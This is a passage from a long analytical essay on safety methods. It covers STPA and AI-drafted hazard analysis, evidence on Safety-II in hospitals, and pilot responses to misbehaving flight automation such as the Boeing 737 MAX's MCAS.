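STPA can also be laborious. The ward's control structure lists about ten commands, so asking four questions about each makes 40. If half of those questions reveal an unsafe command, and each unsafe command has four scenarios, the analysts have to write 80 scenarios for one small part of a hospital. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model coarse because a complete one would have been too dense for an exploratory study. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, to help new analysts who get stuck and to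 help reviewers find gaps.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers with the third and fourth steps of STPA, arguing that this could make the work faster and more consistent. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft scenarios for their study, but they warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider.

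In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) tries to estimate how large this effect might be. An engineer who starts from an AI draft tends to think within its categories and to spend time checking it instead of looking for what it missed. The engineer may also doubt any hazard the AI left out, and managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique assumes that an analyst working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the analyst reviews the AI's draft, the four effects reduce the analyst's ability to find further hazards to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about a tenth of its usual level. The analyst then finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, which raises the total from 65% to 68%. The table compares this result with those of other ways of working.

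| Way of working | Hazards found in Siddique's model |
|---|---|
| One analyst alone | 85% |
| AI writes a draft and one analyst reviews it | 68% |
| Analyst does the reasoning and AI does the formatting | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Analyst works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations rather than measuring them, and some seem harsh. The 0.3, for instance, assumes that an analyst who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much, although people probably find the most obvious hazards first. The AI also adds almost nothing to the 88%, because the formula gives nearly the same result for the three analysts without it.

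The results also depend heavily on how good the AI is. By Siddique's formula, an analyst reviewing an AI draft would do as well as an unaided analyst once the AI could find about 84% of hazards alone. (The paper gives 74%, apparently an arithmetic error.) Siddique cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote, but current models are far more capable. That study also concerned errors in what the AI wrote, which reviewers notice more easily than omissions.

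Even without reliable numbers, having people work before they see the AI's answers takes little effort. The ward's nurses and engineers could list unsafe commands themselves before looking at the AI's list, and note which list each hazard came from. After a few such analyses, the hospital would know how much the AI and the staff each find that the other misses.

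## Does studying successful work reduce harm?

A hospital with little time for learning can study the few insulin doses that went wrong or the many that went right. Hollnagel recommends giving more of that time to the successes, because ordinary work is far more common than accidents. Leveson objects that success leads to overconfidence, and that it shows only how a system performs in conditions it has already encountered.

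A small calculation supports her point about conditions. If lunch is seriously late once a month, someone who watches 20 random lunches has about an even chance of seeing a late one. If a late lunch coincides with a new arrival from theatre only once in 1,000 lunches, the chance of seeing both together is about 2%. An observer who misses it will probably conclude that the ward copes well. Nurses who have worked there for ten years may remember such a day, so interviews partly make up for what observation misses.

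The best argument for studying success is that investigators can't interpret accidents without it. Suppose they look at ten cases of low blood sugar and find that in nine of them the nurse had confirmed the dose a few minutes early. If nurses confirm 90% of all doses early, confirming early makes no difference to the risk. If they confirm only 30% early, a dose confirmed early is 21 times as likely to lead to low blood sugar as one confirmed on time. To find out which is true, the investigators also have to look at the doses that went well.

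Leveson's warning about overconfidence applies mainly to managers who treat a run of successes as proof of safety, as NASA's did before the loss of *Columbia*. It would also apply to a hospital that only celebrated its successes. But Hollnagel wants managers to find out how the work succeeded, and they might discover that it nearly failed.

Both arguments are plausible, so a trial is needed to show which matters more. A health service could randomly assign some wards to study ordinary work and the others to spend the same hours studying incidents. Reviewers who did not know which group each ward was in would read patients' records and count injuries. Incident reports would be a poor measure, because a programme that made staff more willing to report would seem to make care worse. If 10% of patients suffered harm at the start, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have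 an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. It would need more in practice because patients on the same ward share staff, but a few large hospitals could provide enough.

### What researchers have measured

Health services adopted Safety-II while evidence of this kind was scarce. In July 2019 the National Health Service in England published a patient safety strategy that aims to embed Safety-II principles. Leistikow and Bal (2020) report in *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple* that Dutch federations of hospitals, health professionals and patients made Safety-II one of three pillars of their national strategy.

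Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the evidence in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*. They searched eight databases in February 2023 and, from 5,298 records, kept 22 articles describing 16 tools. Seventeen of the articles reported empirical research, all from high-income countries, and the other five only described a tool. They left out FRAM and two older ways of learning from strong performance because other reviews already covered them.

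| Kind of tool | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of colleagues' good work | 6 | In Learning from Excellence, staff fill in a form praising a colleague, and a team looks for lessons |
| Debriefing | 6 | Dutch surgeons discuss operations that went well alongside complications |
| Short team meetings | 3 | Staff on a Swedish neonatal unit discuss how they succeeded that day |
| Interviews and observation | 3 | Researchers watch how British hospital staff cope when demand exceeds capacity |
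| Analysis of incident reports | 2 | Researchers in London check what investigators missed about everyday work |
| Comparison of regions | 1 | Ten Italian regions identify their best units and share what those units do |
| Questions during work | 1 | Staff handling blood transfusions describe a recent difficulty and what they did about it |

Most of the researchers asked staff what they thought of the tool. In one children's intensive care unit, 93% agreed that reporting excellence can improve morale and 87% that it can improve care. Only a few studies used objective measures, which were antibiotic use, cardiac arrests and the number of reported incidents that did not affect patients. Of these, only cardiac arrests directly measure harm. Birkeli and colleagues concluded that few studies had examined patient outcomes and recommended that future research do so.

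The London study is the best support in the review for studying everyday work. Its researchers reread hospitals' investigations of "never events", serious incidents that should not happen. They found 144 mismatches, either between what the work required and what staff had available, or between how the work was planned and how it was done. The hospitals' investigators had proposed no action for just under half of them. This shows that conventional investigations miss a lot, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer if investigators noticed more.

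There is plenty of ordinary work to study, but studying it properly takes a lot of time. In the studies that observed British hospital staff, the researchers spent 60 to 104 hours watching, and one team also did 15 interviews of 45 to 90 minutes each.

### The most promising results

The cardiac arrest result comes from *Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit* (McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly, 2017). In an exercise called "save of the month", staff at a British hospital picked a case that had gone well, asked what had made the difference, and tried to make that happen more reliably. According to the review, the rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half.

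It is hard to credit this to learning from success, because the team also looked for unreliable steps in how staff noticed and treated patients who were getting worse, and then standardised those steps, which is ordinary Safety-I work. The unit had also started with one of the highest arrest rates in its organisation. Units with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat whatever anyone does, because the bad figures are partly due to chance.

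*Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to reduce antibiotic use with praise alone in a children's intensive care unit in Birmingham, England. When someone wrote a prescription that met a "gold standard", or gave a new antibiotic promptly, the project team sent that person a report explaining what they had done well and why it helped. The team produced 554 of these reports in six months and held 76 short interviews about how to repeat the successes.

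Antibiotic use fell 6.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed per day. Use of meropenem, which kills a wide range of bacteria, fell 17.6%. The share of prescriptions meeting the standard rose from 46% to 73%, and the rate of infections caught in hospital did not change significantly. However, staff did not get better at recording when they had decided to treat a patient. Jones and colleagues suggest that this was because praise for recording this was spread over about 300 people, whereas only about 30 wrote prescriptions.

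These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a single unit with no comparison group, at a time when the health service was already requiring hospitals to use fewer antibiotics each year. Staff also began reviewing prescriptions more often, although nobody had praised them for it, perhaps because they knew someone was watching. A more basic problem with treating this as a test of Safety-II is that the project team had decided in advance what a good prescription looked like and rewarded people for writing one. Getting staff to follow a standard is different from discovering how they make the work succeed. The interviews came closer to that, since the team took further ideas for improvement from them.

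### Two disappointing results

Unlike the Birmingham project, a Norwegian study had a comparison group. In *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed nurses in a surgical recovery unit that introduced Learning from Excellence in November 2022. They compared the unit's yearly staff surveys from 2021 to 2024 with those of an intensive care unit in the same hospital that did not use the programme.

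The survey covered work engagement, teamwork, working conditions and safety climate, which includes whether staff feel able to speak up. None of the four changed significantly relative to the comparison unit. The study's estimates imply that about 90% of safety climate answers were positive before the programme and 89% afterwards, compared with 84% and 85% in the intensive care unit.

Because 90% of answers were already positive, they had little room to improve. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For teamwork, the results are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a positive answer to double the odds. The researchers did not measure patient harm, so the programme could have made patients safer without changing the survey answers.

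In interviews, the nurses said the praise made them happier and more confident, but that colleagues who never received any might feel jealous or left out. After six months, the unit stopped reading out a success story before each shift, partly for this reason.

The Swedish meetings in the table came closer to what Hollnagel has in mind, and he helped to develop them. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) describes how a 16-bed unit for newborn babies introduced them in October 2018. Staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to discuss questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" The unit planned to meet every day but later cut the meetings to twice a week.

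Four rounds of questionnaires found few differences in safety culture, and one of them was a decline. Staff gave lower ratings in December 2020 than in October 2019 to the statement that they point out when something is about to go wrong. The pandemic began between those dates, and there was no comparison unit, so the meetings may not have caused the decline.

Staff found it hard to describe what goes well, which is more worrying for Safety-II. Once they had solved a problem, they took it for granted. A nurse on the insulin ward might likewise not think that looking for the lunch trolley was worth reporting. More specific questions may help. The Swedish unit eventually tried some, including what staff had done to make sure that all the children got food.

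### From description to improvement

Even a good description of ordinary work does not show a hospital what to change. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II, but in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (2022) they find that researchers have mostly described how staff work, often with FRAM, and have struggled to show that anything improved. Managers who then want to control dangerous variation tend to fall back on rules and barriers.

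Verhagen and colleagues suggest that hospitals start with problems that incidents have already revealed and then study the everyday work around them. The investigator would ask what was ordinary about the case instead of what was extraordinary. They describe a secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery. When a plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the doctor to ask whether it was deliberate. This was not a formal part of the job, so an investigator who looked only at the official procedure would miss it.

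Their advice on measurement is less convincing. They find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, which is how Safety-I measures success. They suggest using portfolios of work, as teachers may do to assess competence. A portfolio could show that a ward was learning, but patients need to know whether they are less likely to get hurt. Hollnagel's own fuller definition of going right implies that injuries should become rarer if Safety-II works.

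Verhagen and colleagues also propose reinterpreting successful projects that did not set out to use Safety-II. In the Michigan Keystone project, for instance, intensive care units used a checklist and a cart that held all the supplies to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. The checklist looks like Safety-I, but each team had to adapt it to its own work, which Verhagen and colleagues think may explain part of the success. They may be right, but the result fits both accounts, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

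### Cooper's critique

M. D. Cooper is much harsher in *The Emperor has no clothes*, which criticises Safety-II and some related workplace safety movements. Cooper wrote that no published, peer-reviewed evidence showed whether any of their propositions were valid, and that they had no practical methods of their own for improving safety except FRAM, an analytical tool.

Cooper's best evidence comes from Australian construction firms, which have measured the steps managers take to improve safety since 1994. Researchers rarely found reliable links between these measures and injuries. This is a reason for hospitals to be cautious about counting good practices instead of harm.

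Some of Cooper's other arguments are weaker. Cooper points out that if 99.9% of America's 125 million workers came through a year unharmed, 125,000 could still die, compared with the 5,333 who died of work injuries in 2019. This shows that 99.9% would be a terrible target, but Hollnagel does not propose it as one. Cooper also describes deep-sea fishing captains who decide everything themselves and keep working in dangerous conditions as resilience engineering in action, and adds that fatal accidents halve once formal safety structures are in place. But working through bad weather is not the same as studying how crews get home safely, and the white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues does not recommend abolishing rules.

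The claim that there was no evidence at all was also too sweeping, since Jones and colleagues had published their results in 2019 and presented them as some support for Safety-II. But Cooper's complaint has held up well on the narrower question of whether Safety-II reduces injuries. Verhagen and colleagues, who want Safety-II to succeed, agree that studies of its effectiveness seem scarce. They partly blame safety science's traditional research methods, and ask Safety-II's advocates to explain how each intervention is supposed to work so that others can test it. Cooper asked for field experiments with clear hypotheses and measured outcomes. The Norwegian study is a step in that direction, and it found no clear benefit.

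### How could an inspector judge adaptive capacity?

An inspector can easily check whether a ward has a protocol for late meals, but would find it much harder to check whether the nurses would cope with something no protocol covers. A hospital that has had no recent accidents could claim to be good at adapting when it has only been lucky.

Leistikow, who works for the Dutch health inspectorate, and Bal point out that the inspector and the hospital would first have to agree on what "right" means. A hospital can avoid injuring patients and still give poor care, they argue, just as a driver can avoid crashing and still drive unsafely.

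Dutch inspectors have tried giving organisations more freedom. Providers of care for disabled people now submit a yearly quality report in any form they like, and inspectors use it to start a conversation. Several providers responded by writing guidelines for these reports, which suggests that they were uneasy without rules. The inspectorate also required hospitals to offer support from colleagues to staff involved in serious incidents. The share of investigation reports that mentioned such support rose from 40% in 2013 to 100% in 2016, although a mention does not show that the support was good.

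Leistikow and Bal recommend checking for consistency. On the insulin ward, the inspector would ask the managers how nurses find out that lunch is late, then go to the ward at noon and watch. This would expose managers who don't know how their ward works, but the inspector would also need a minimum standard to identify a ward where everyone agrees on an unsafe routine.

An inspector could set a standard by running a drill. The inspector could announce that the dosing software is down and lunch is an hour late, then time how long the nurses take to say what they would do for each patient on insulin, and pass or fail the hospital on the result. But hospitals would soon rehearse that drill, so inspectors would have to keep changing it, and hospitals might then complain that they could not know what was expected of them.

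After a serious accident, an inspector can rely even less on Safety-II. Leistikow and Bal describe a patient who died because nobody carried out an ultrasound scan that a doctor had ordered. The family and the public will want to know why the scan wasn't done. If the hospital explained only how scans usually get done, people would think it was avoiding responsibility. Leistikow and Bal therefore want investigators to explain both, and they conclude that regulation can probably never rest on Safety-II alone.

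### Conventional programmes by the same standard

Demanding controlled trials of Safety-II but not of its rivals would be unfair. The closest conventional equivalent is the safety management system, an organised way of assigning responsibility for safety, finding risks, checking performance and training staff. In *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on such systems in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted one nationally.

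From 2008 to 2012, a Dutch programme aimed to halve preventable harm by requiring every public hospital to set up a safety management system and work on ten priorities, such as preventing patient mix-ups. Potentially preventable adverse events were 45% lower in 2011 and 2012 than in 2008. After researchers adjusted for changes in the mix of patients and for similarities between patients treated in the same place, the reduction was 30% and no longer statistically significant.

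This is better evidence than most Safety-II studies offer, because the researchers measured patient harm across a whole country. But every public hospital took part, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can separate the effect of the management system from that of the ten priorities. The Dutch began a new national programme based on Safety-II in 2020, and de Bell and colleagues say the effects of such newer approaches still need evaluation.

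An earlier British programme, the Safer Patients Initiative, did have a comparison group. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a review of attempts to change hospitals, describes an evaluation of four hospitals in the programme and 18 others. Of 11 measures from staff surveys, only one changed in favour of the programme, which could easily be due to chance. Programmes of either kind seem to have trouble changing staff survey answers, so the Norwegian result for Learning from Excellence looks less like a failure specific to Safety-II.

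There is even less evidence that Safety-III reduces harm in hospitals. Leveson writes that her approach has significantly reduced accident rates in aviation and other industries, but she describes only how it could reduce harm in healthcare. Evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is relevant, but patients benefit only if hospitals then fix those hazards.

On current evidence, a hospital that can fund only one project should probably choose a specific measure against a known danger, such as a catheter checklist, over any general programme. Studying ordinary work could still help the hospital adapt the checklist to each ward.

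### Learning from ordinary flights

Airlines have a much better safety record than hospitals, and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, credits Safety-I with great success in reducing the risk of flying. But it also wants airlines to learn from flights on which nothing went wrong. The Foundation (2022) argues in a note on "Learning From All Operations" that changes in a system often give weak signals in advance, and that people who know the full range of everyday work can spot them early. This is a good reason to record what crews do on normal flights, but an airline cannot use it to estimate how many accidents the recording would prevent.

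A single airline could not easily tell by counting accidents whether studying successful work reduces harm. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per five million flights, or one every ten years. If learning from ordinary flights halved the risk, the average would fall to one every 20 years, but the airline would need many decades of records to distinguish the two rates.

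The airline would therefore have to count something more common, such as landing approaches that are too fast or too high. It could introduce the programme at some of its bases first and see whether crews there had fewer bad approaches than crews elsewhere. This would fairly test whether studying normal flights improves normal flying. It would reveal less about rare emergencies, which may have different causes from everyday mistakes and might never happen with an observer in the cockpit. An airline has to recreate emergencies in a simulator to learn how crews handle them.

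## What pilots do when flight automation misbehaves

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that airline crews use automation for 90% of flight time. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would be on board for about 80 hours of manual flying, and would do about 40 of them if the two pilots share the work equally. Airlines should want to automate the remaining 10% if people are mainly a source of error, but they need pilots who can still step in if people supply the adaptability that automation lacks.

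The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they can't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and they lose the skill to take over if they rarely practise it. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training operators.

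In a later paper with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems, including dependence on automation, that have since led to accidents. *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes pilots who are fully confident only when all the automation is working and who hesitate to switch any of it off.

Bainbridge's argument explains why a crew may struggle when automation fails. It does not show how often such failures happen or how many accidents automation prevents.

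### Fourteen rescues

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), written for the FAA, reviews 92 publications and analyses 14 accidents from 1988 to 2018 in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. It classifies the crews' useful actions using Rasmussen's distinction between practised skill, following a known rule, and reasoning through a new problem. The crews prevented worse outcomes mainly by adapting a rule that did not quite fit or inventing a solution where no rule existed.

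In 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst after take-off from Singapore and damaged the wing. The computer presented the crew with procedures for more than 50 faults. One procedure was to move fuel from the intact wing into the damaged one, but the crew refused because they could see that the damaged wing was leaking. They needed 50 minutes to work through the procedures, with five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two, but nobody was hurt.

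In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke up and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this failure too unlikely to plan for, so the crew had no procedure to adapt. The crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

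These rescues show what pilots can do, but they don't measure average performance, because Sarter and colleagues picked accidents in which the crews had done well. They also deliberately left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis, which matters for one of the 14 accidents, Air Transat flight 236. In 2001 its pilots glided an Airbus A330 to the Azores after both engines ran out of fuel, and all 306 people survived. But the fuel ran out partly because the pilots had responded to a fuel imbalance by opening a valve that let fuel from the intact side flow towards a leak. The Qantas crew refused to do much the same thing nine years later.

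Sarter and colleagues also compared five flights that lost power in both engines. In the three with better outcomes, the pilots communicated well and stayed calm, and in the two with the most deaths they did not. The comparison can't show that calmness made the difference, because it covers only five flights with known outcomes, and they lost power at very different altitudes. In one of the two worst cases, TransAsia flight 235, only one engine had failed. The crew shut down the other by mistake, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

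### Twenty ordinary malfunctions

Most adaptation is less dramatic. According to Sarter and colleagues, American Airlines found through its programme for learning from normal flights that crews had to adapt standard procedures on 42% of flights because of weather, air traffic control or equipment problems. Few of those flights would have crashed if the crews hadn't adapted, so the figure is a better measure of how incomplete the procedures are than of how many accidents pilots prevent.

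In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023), Chandra, Sparko and Kendra of the US government's Volpe Center studied cases that were more serious than routine but short of catastrophic. They searched a database of confidential reports that pilots and others file after safety problems, and found 456 records. They dropped those with little detail and read the rest in random order until they had 20 in which a malfunction could have affected control of the aircraft.

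In about half of the 20 cases, crews had trouble working out what was wrong. On one Boeing 737, the guidance symbols on the captain's display kept vanishing and returning, a throttle advanced unexpectedly, and a light warned of low fuel pressure although the aircraft had ten tonnes of fuel. The crew could not get an explanation from the handbook or the airline's maintenance staff, so they turned back and landed overweight. Checklists worked in most cases but could be inadequate when several things failed together. Crews could rarely fix the problem in flight, and nearly all of them diverted or turned back. Chandra and colleagues noticed that crews found it hard to decide when to stop investigating and start planning to land.

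Diverting is probably the most important form of adaptation here, because a crew can do it without understanding the fault. Automation could do some of this too. A system could land at the nearest suitable airport whenever its readings stopped making sense, without having to reason like the crew of United 232, although it would need to recognise when that had happened.

The reports are limited because pilots wrote them from memory and only crews who survived could write them. They also show people causing trouble, not just resolving it. One crew misread the list of faults an aircraft may legally depart with, took off in an aircraft that was unsafe to fly, and found on final approach that the first officer's switch would not disconnect the autopilot. The captain's switch worked, so they swapped roles and landed.

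### Wrong, strong and silent

An automated system that can't detect that its model of the world is wrong may take an action that would be right if the model were accurate. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such "literal-minded" machines in 1950. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) argues that this danger is growing as designers give automation more authority.

Dekker and Woods describe misbehaving automation as wrong, strong and silent. It is wrong because its model of the situation does not match reality. It is strong because it can act on that model without the pilots' approval, and sometimes against their efforts. It is silent when the cockpit displays don't show what it is doing or will do next. Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often hard to redirect, so a pilot who understands what is happening may still be unable to stop it.

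A system with the same false assumptions would be much less dangerous if it had little power to act or showed clearly what it was doing. If the dosing software on the insulin ward wrongly assumes that lunch is on time, the nurse can decline its recommendation. If the software also controlled the pump and displayed nothing until it had delivered the insulin, the same error would be much harder to catch.

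Mike Rayo and colleagues reanalysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents in 2025 to trace how mismatches developed between the crew, the automation and the actual situation. According to Woods's December 2025 summary of their findings, automated systems overrode crews who were trying to recover, and masked the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Hidden links between systems also left backups vulnerable to common-cause failure, as at Fukushima.

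Rayo and colleagues also found that crews played a central part in resolving these problems, mostly by changing which automated systems were on and what each controlled. The 18 cases can't show how often crews succeed. Although the study's title mentions automation helping as well as hindering, all six main findings in the summary concern ways it made things harder.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main example in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with the nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the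 movement, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later, and could keep doing so as long as the sensor reading stayed high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times while facing a false stall warning and conflicting speed and height readings. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea.

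Boeing then told crews to respond by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and turning a hand wheel instead. When a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew switched off the motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel, partly because its engines were still at take-off thrust. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

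MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received, as the braking software did at Warsaw. It acted powerfully on the aircraft without any indication to the pilots that it was doing so. Boeing had intended an alert to appear in the cockpit when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, and the FAA found out only afterwards.

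A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the evening before, with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they switched off the motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely. Pilots could overcome the failure, but the next morning's crash showed that an airline could not count on them to do so.

### What each position would have changed

Standard Safety-I methods require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, which should have ruled out this design. But Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. With a more careful Safety-I analysis, Boeing would have tested that assumption and made MCAS compare the two sensors.

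For most phases of flight, FAA guidance accepts a three-second delay between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction and correcting it. A 1997 simulator study described by Chandra and colleagues gave reason to doubt that pilots respond this quickly. In it, 25 private and other non-airline pilots dealt with a runaway trim motor, a fault similar to a false MCAS activation. They took an average of 10 seconds to react and another 35 to pull the circuit breaker that solved the problem. The figures are not directly comparable, because airline pilots are better trained and the 10 seconds include noticing the fault. But Boeing's pilots also had to find the right response among several alarms, which the pilots in the study did not have to do.

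Comparing two sensors would probably have prevented both MAX crashes, but more sensors are not always enough. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three units supplying the same kind of reading. Its software dealt with a false spike by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. In 2008 one unit produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which the designers had not allowed for, and the aircraft twice pitched down without warning, seriously injuring 12 people. The captain could not diagnose the fault, but he flew by hand using the first officer's display and landed. He had the advantage of cruising height, whereas the MAX crews had just taken off.

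A Safety-III analysis would begin with the nose-down command instead of the sensor, and identify when that command is dangerous. It is dangerous whenever the nose is not actually too high, whatever caused the error. Engineers would therefore limit how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that pilots could always overcome it, and would show pilots when it was acting. These measures might also have helped against a fault like the one on Qantas 72, which the comparison of sensors failed to catch. Leveson's three conditions for catching a problem (information, time and a way to act) closely match what the Ethiopian crew lacked.

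Safety-III would also cover the organisations. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to check designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether one bad sensor could trigger MCAS, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. In Leveson's terms, the question was feedback that failed to change a controller's mistaken model. All these requirements are much easier to write now than they were in 2015, and a team using STPA then might not have found them.

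Safety-II had less to offer before the first crash, because MCAS almost never acted on an ordinary flight and watching thousands of them would have revealed little about it. But the successful flight the evening before the crash was the kind of event Hollnagel wants organisations to study. The crew reported faulty speed and height readings, but did not record the stall warning or that they had needed to switch off the trim motor. The next crew therefore flew an aircraft with a dangerous fault without being told how the previous crew had handled it.

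The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and can't push it further than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also fixed the alert, and pilots train for the failure in a simulator. The changes to MCAS prevent or limit the hazard, and the alert and training help pilots deal with what remains.

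Dekker and Woods, who are on the adaptation side of the debate, similarly recommend that designers treat strong, silent misbehaviour as a top-level failure in every risk analysis and test programme. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) also emphasises showing crews what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed. Leveson could accept either recommendation. On flight automation, the two camps disagree more about how reliably designers can foresee problems than about what designers should do.

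### Accidents that never happened

The main argument for automation is that it has made some kinds of accident rare. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) tracks accident rates by generation of aircraft. Earlier editions reported large reductions in two of the deadliest kinds of accident. The rate of flying into the ground fell by about 85% with the generation that introduced electronic displays, computerised navigation and terrain warnings. The rate of loss of control in flight fell by about three-quarters with the next generation, whose computers keep pilots from exceeding safe limits. Airbus has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells such aircraft. Automation also does not account for all of the reductions, since airlines improved training and maintenance over the same decades.

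MCAS was one of the systems that can act against a pilot's inputs. Making all such systems weak enough for pilots to ignore would have prevented the MAX crashes, but it would also have removed some of the protection these systems provide when the pilot is wrong.

People who favour more automation also point to human error. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, note that accident statistics cite the crew as a cause in more than 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. This figure leaves out every accident that crews prevented. Collections of rescues are also incomplete, because they leave out the cases in which crews failed.

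An invented example shows how little we can conclude from either count. Suppose that five of ten million flights end in fatal accidents, three caused by crews and two by malfunctions that crews could not overcome. Suppose also that automation alone could not have handled the malfunctions that crews did recover from.

| | Crews rescue 1 flight | Crews rescue 50 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents with pilots | 5 | 5 |
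| Share caused by crews | 60% | 60% |
| Fatal accidents without pilots | 3 | 52 |

Both columns have the same accident record, but removing the pilots would save lives in one and cause a disaster in the other. The break-even point is three rescues. To find out which column is closer to the truth, researchers would have to estimate how many flights would have crashed if the crew had not intervened, and how many of those a better automatic system could have saved.

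Sarter and colleagues answer the last part by arguing that machines lack common sense, can't reason about causes and don't keep learning once in use. Much of this describes the AI of 2021. Newer systems are far more capable, but to fly an airliner they would still have to meet the same demanding standards as other critical equipment. The argument needs new tests, and a simulator is the obvious place to run them. Researchers could present the same failures to crews with different automation, and to the automation alone, without selecting cases by how they ended.

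### Flying with fewer pilots

Some of this testing has begun, because manufacturers and airlines are interested in smaller crews, which would save money on salaries. On long flights, airlines now carry extra pilots so that two can be at the controls while others rest. In reduced-crew operations, an aircraft would carry two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise. In single-pilot operations, it would carry only one, perhaps with help from staff on the ground.

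NASA and the FAA compared these arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the long-term aim was to identify automation that could help two-pilot crews and might eventually allow smaller ones. In one test, Etherington and colleagues made the airspeed readings unreliable. A warning light showed that the readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and the researchers recorded whether pilots noticed the light before louder warnings began.

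| Crew | Noticed the light first |
|---|---|
| Two pilots | 67% |
| Two pilots, one resting | 56% |
| One pilot | 33% |

The second pilot seems to have helped, although a third of full crews missed the light too. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine attempts in each row, and if there were only nine, the first two rows differ by a single attempt. Sarter and colleagues also report that single pilots had a significantly higher workload during failures than two-pilot crews, but they found no significant difference between two-pilot and reduced crews.

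In another experiment, researchers put the first officer in a separate room with a working copy of half the cockpit. The crews performed about as well as when they sat together, though they felt less sure who was doing what. This suggests that a partner on the ground could do part of a second pilot's work. But each of these partners supported only one aircraft. An airline would save little unless one person on the ground supported several, and then two aircraft could need help at once. Remote staff for driverless cars face the same problem.

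ALPA, the main American pilots' union, opposes both arrangements. Its *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) credits the safest period in American aviation partly to having at least two rested pilots in the cockpit at all times. The union has a stake in pilots' jobs, just as airlines have a stake in labour costs. The union's argument also has nothing to compare against, because every large US airliner flew with two pilots throughout that period. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research on letting one pilot fly the cruise alone. It concluded that it could not sufficiently show that doing this in today's cockpits would be as safe as current practice.

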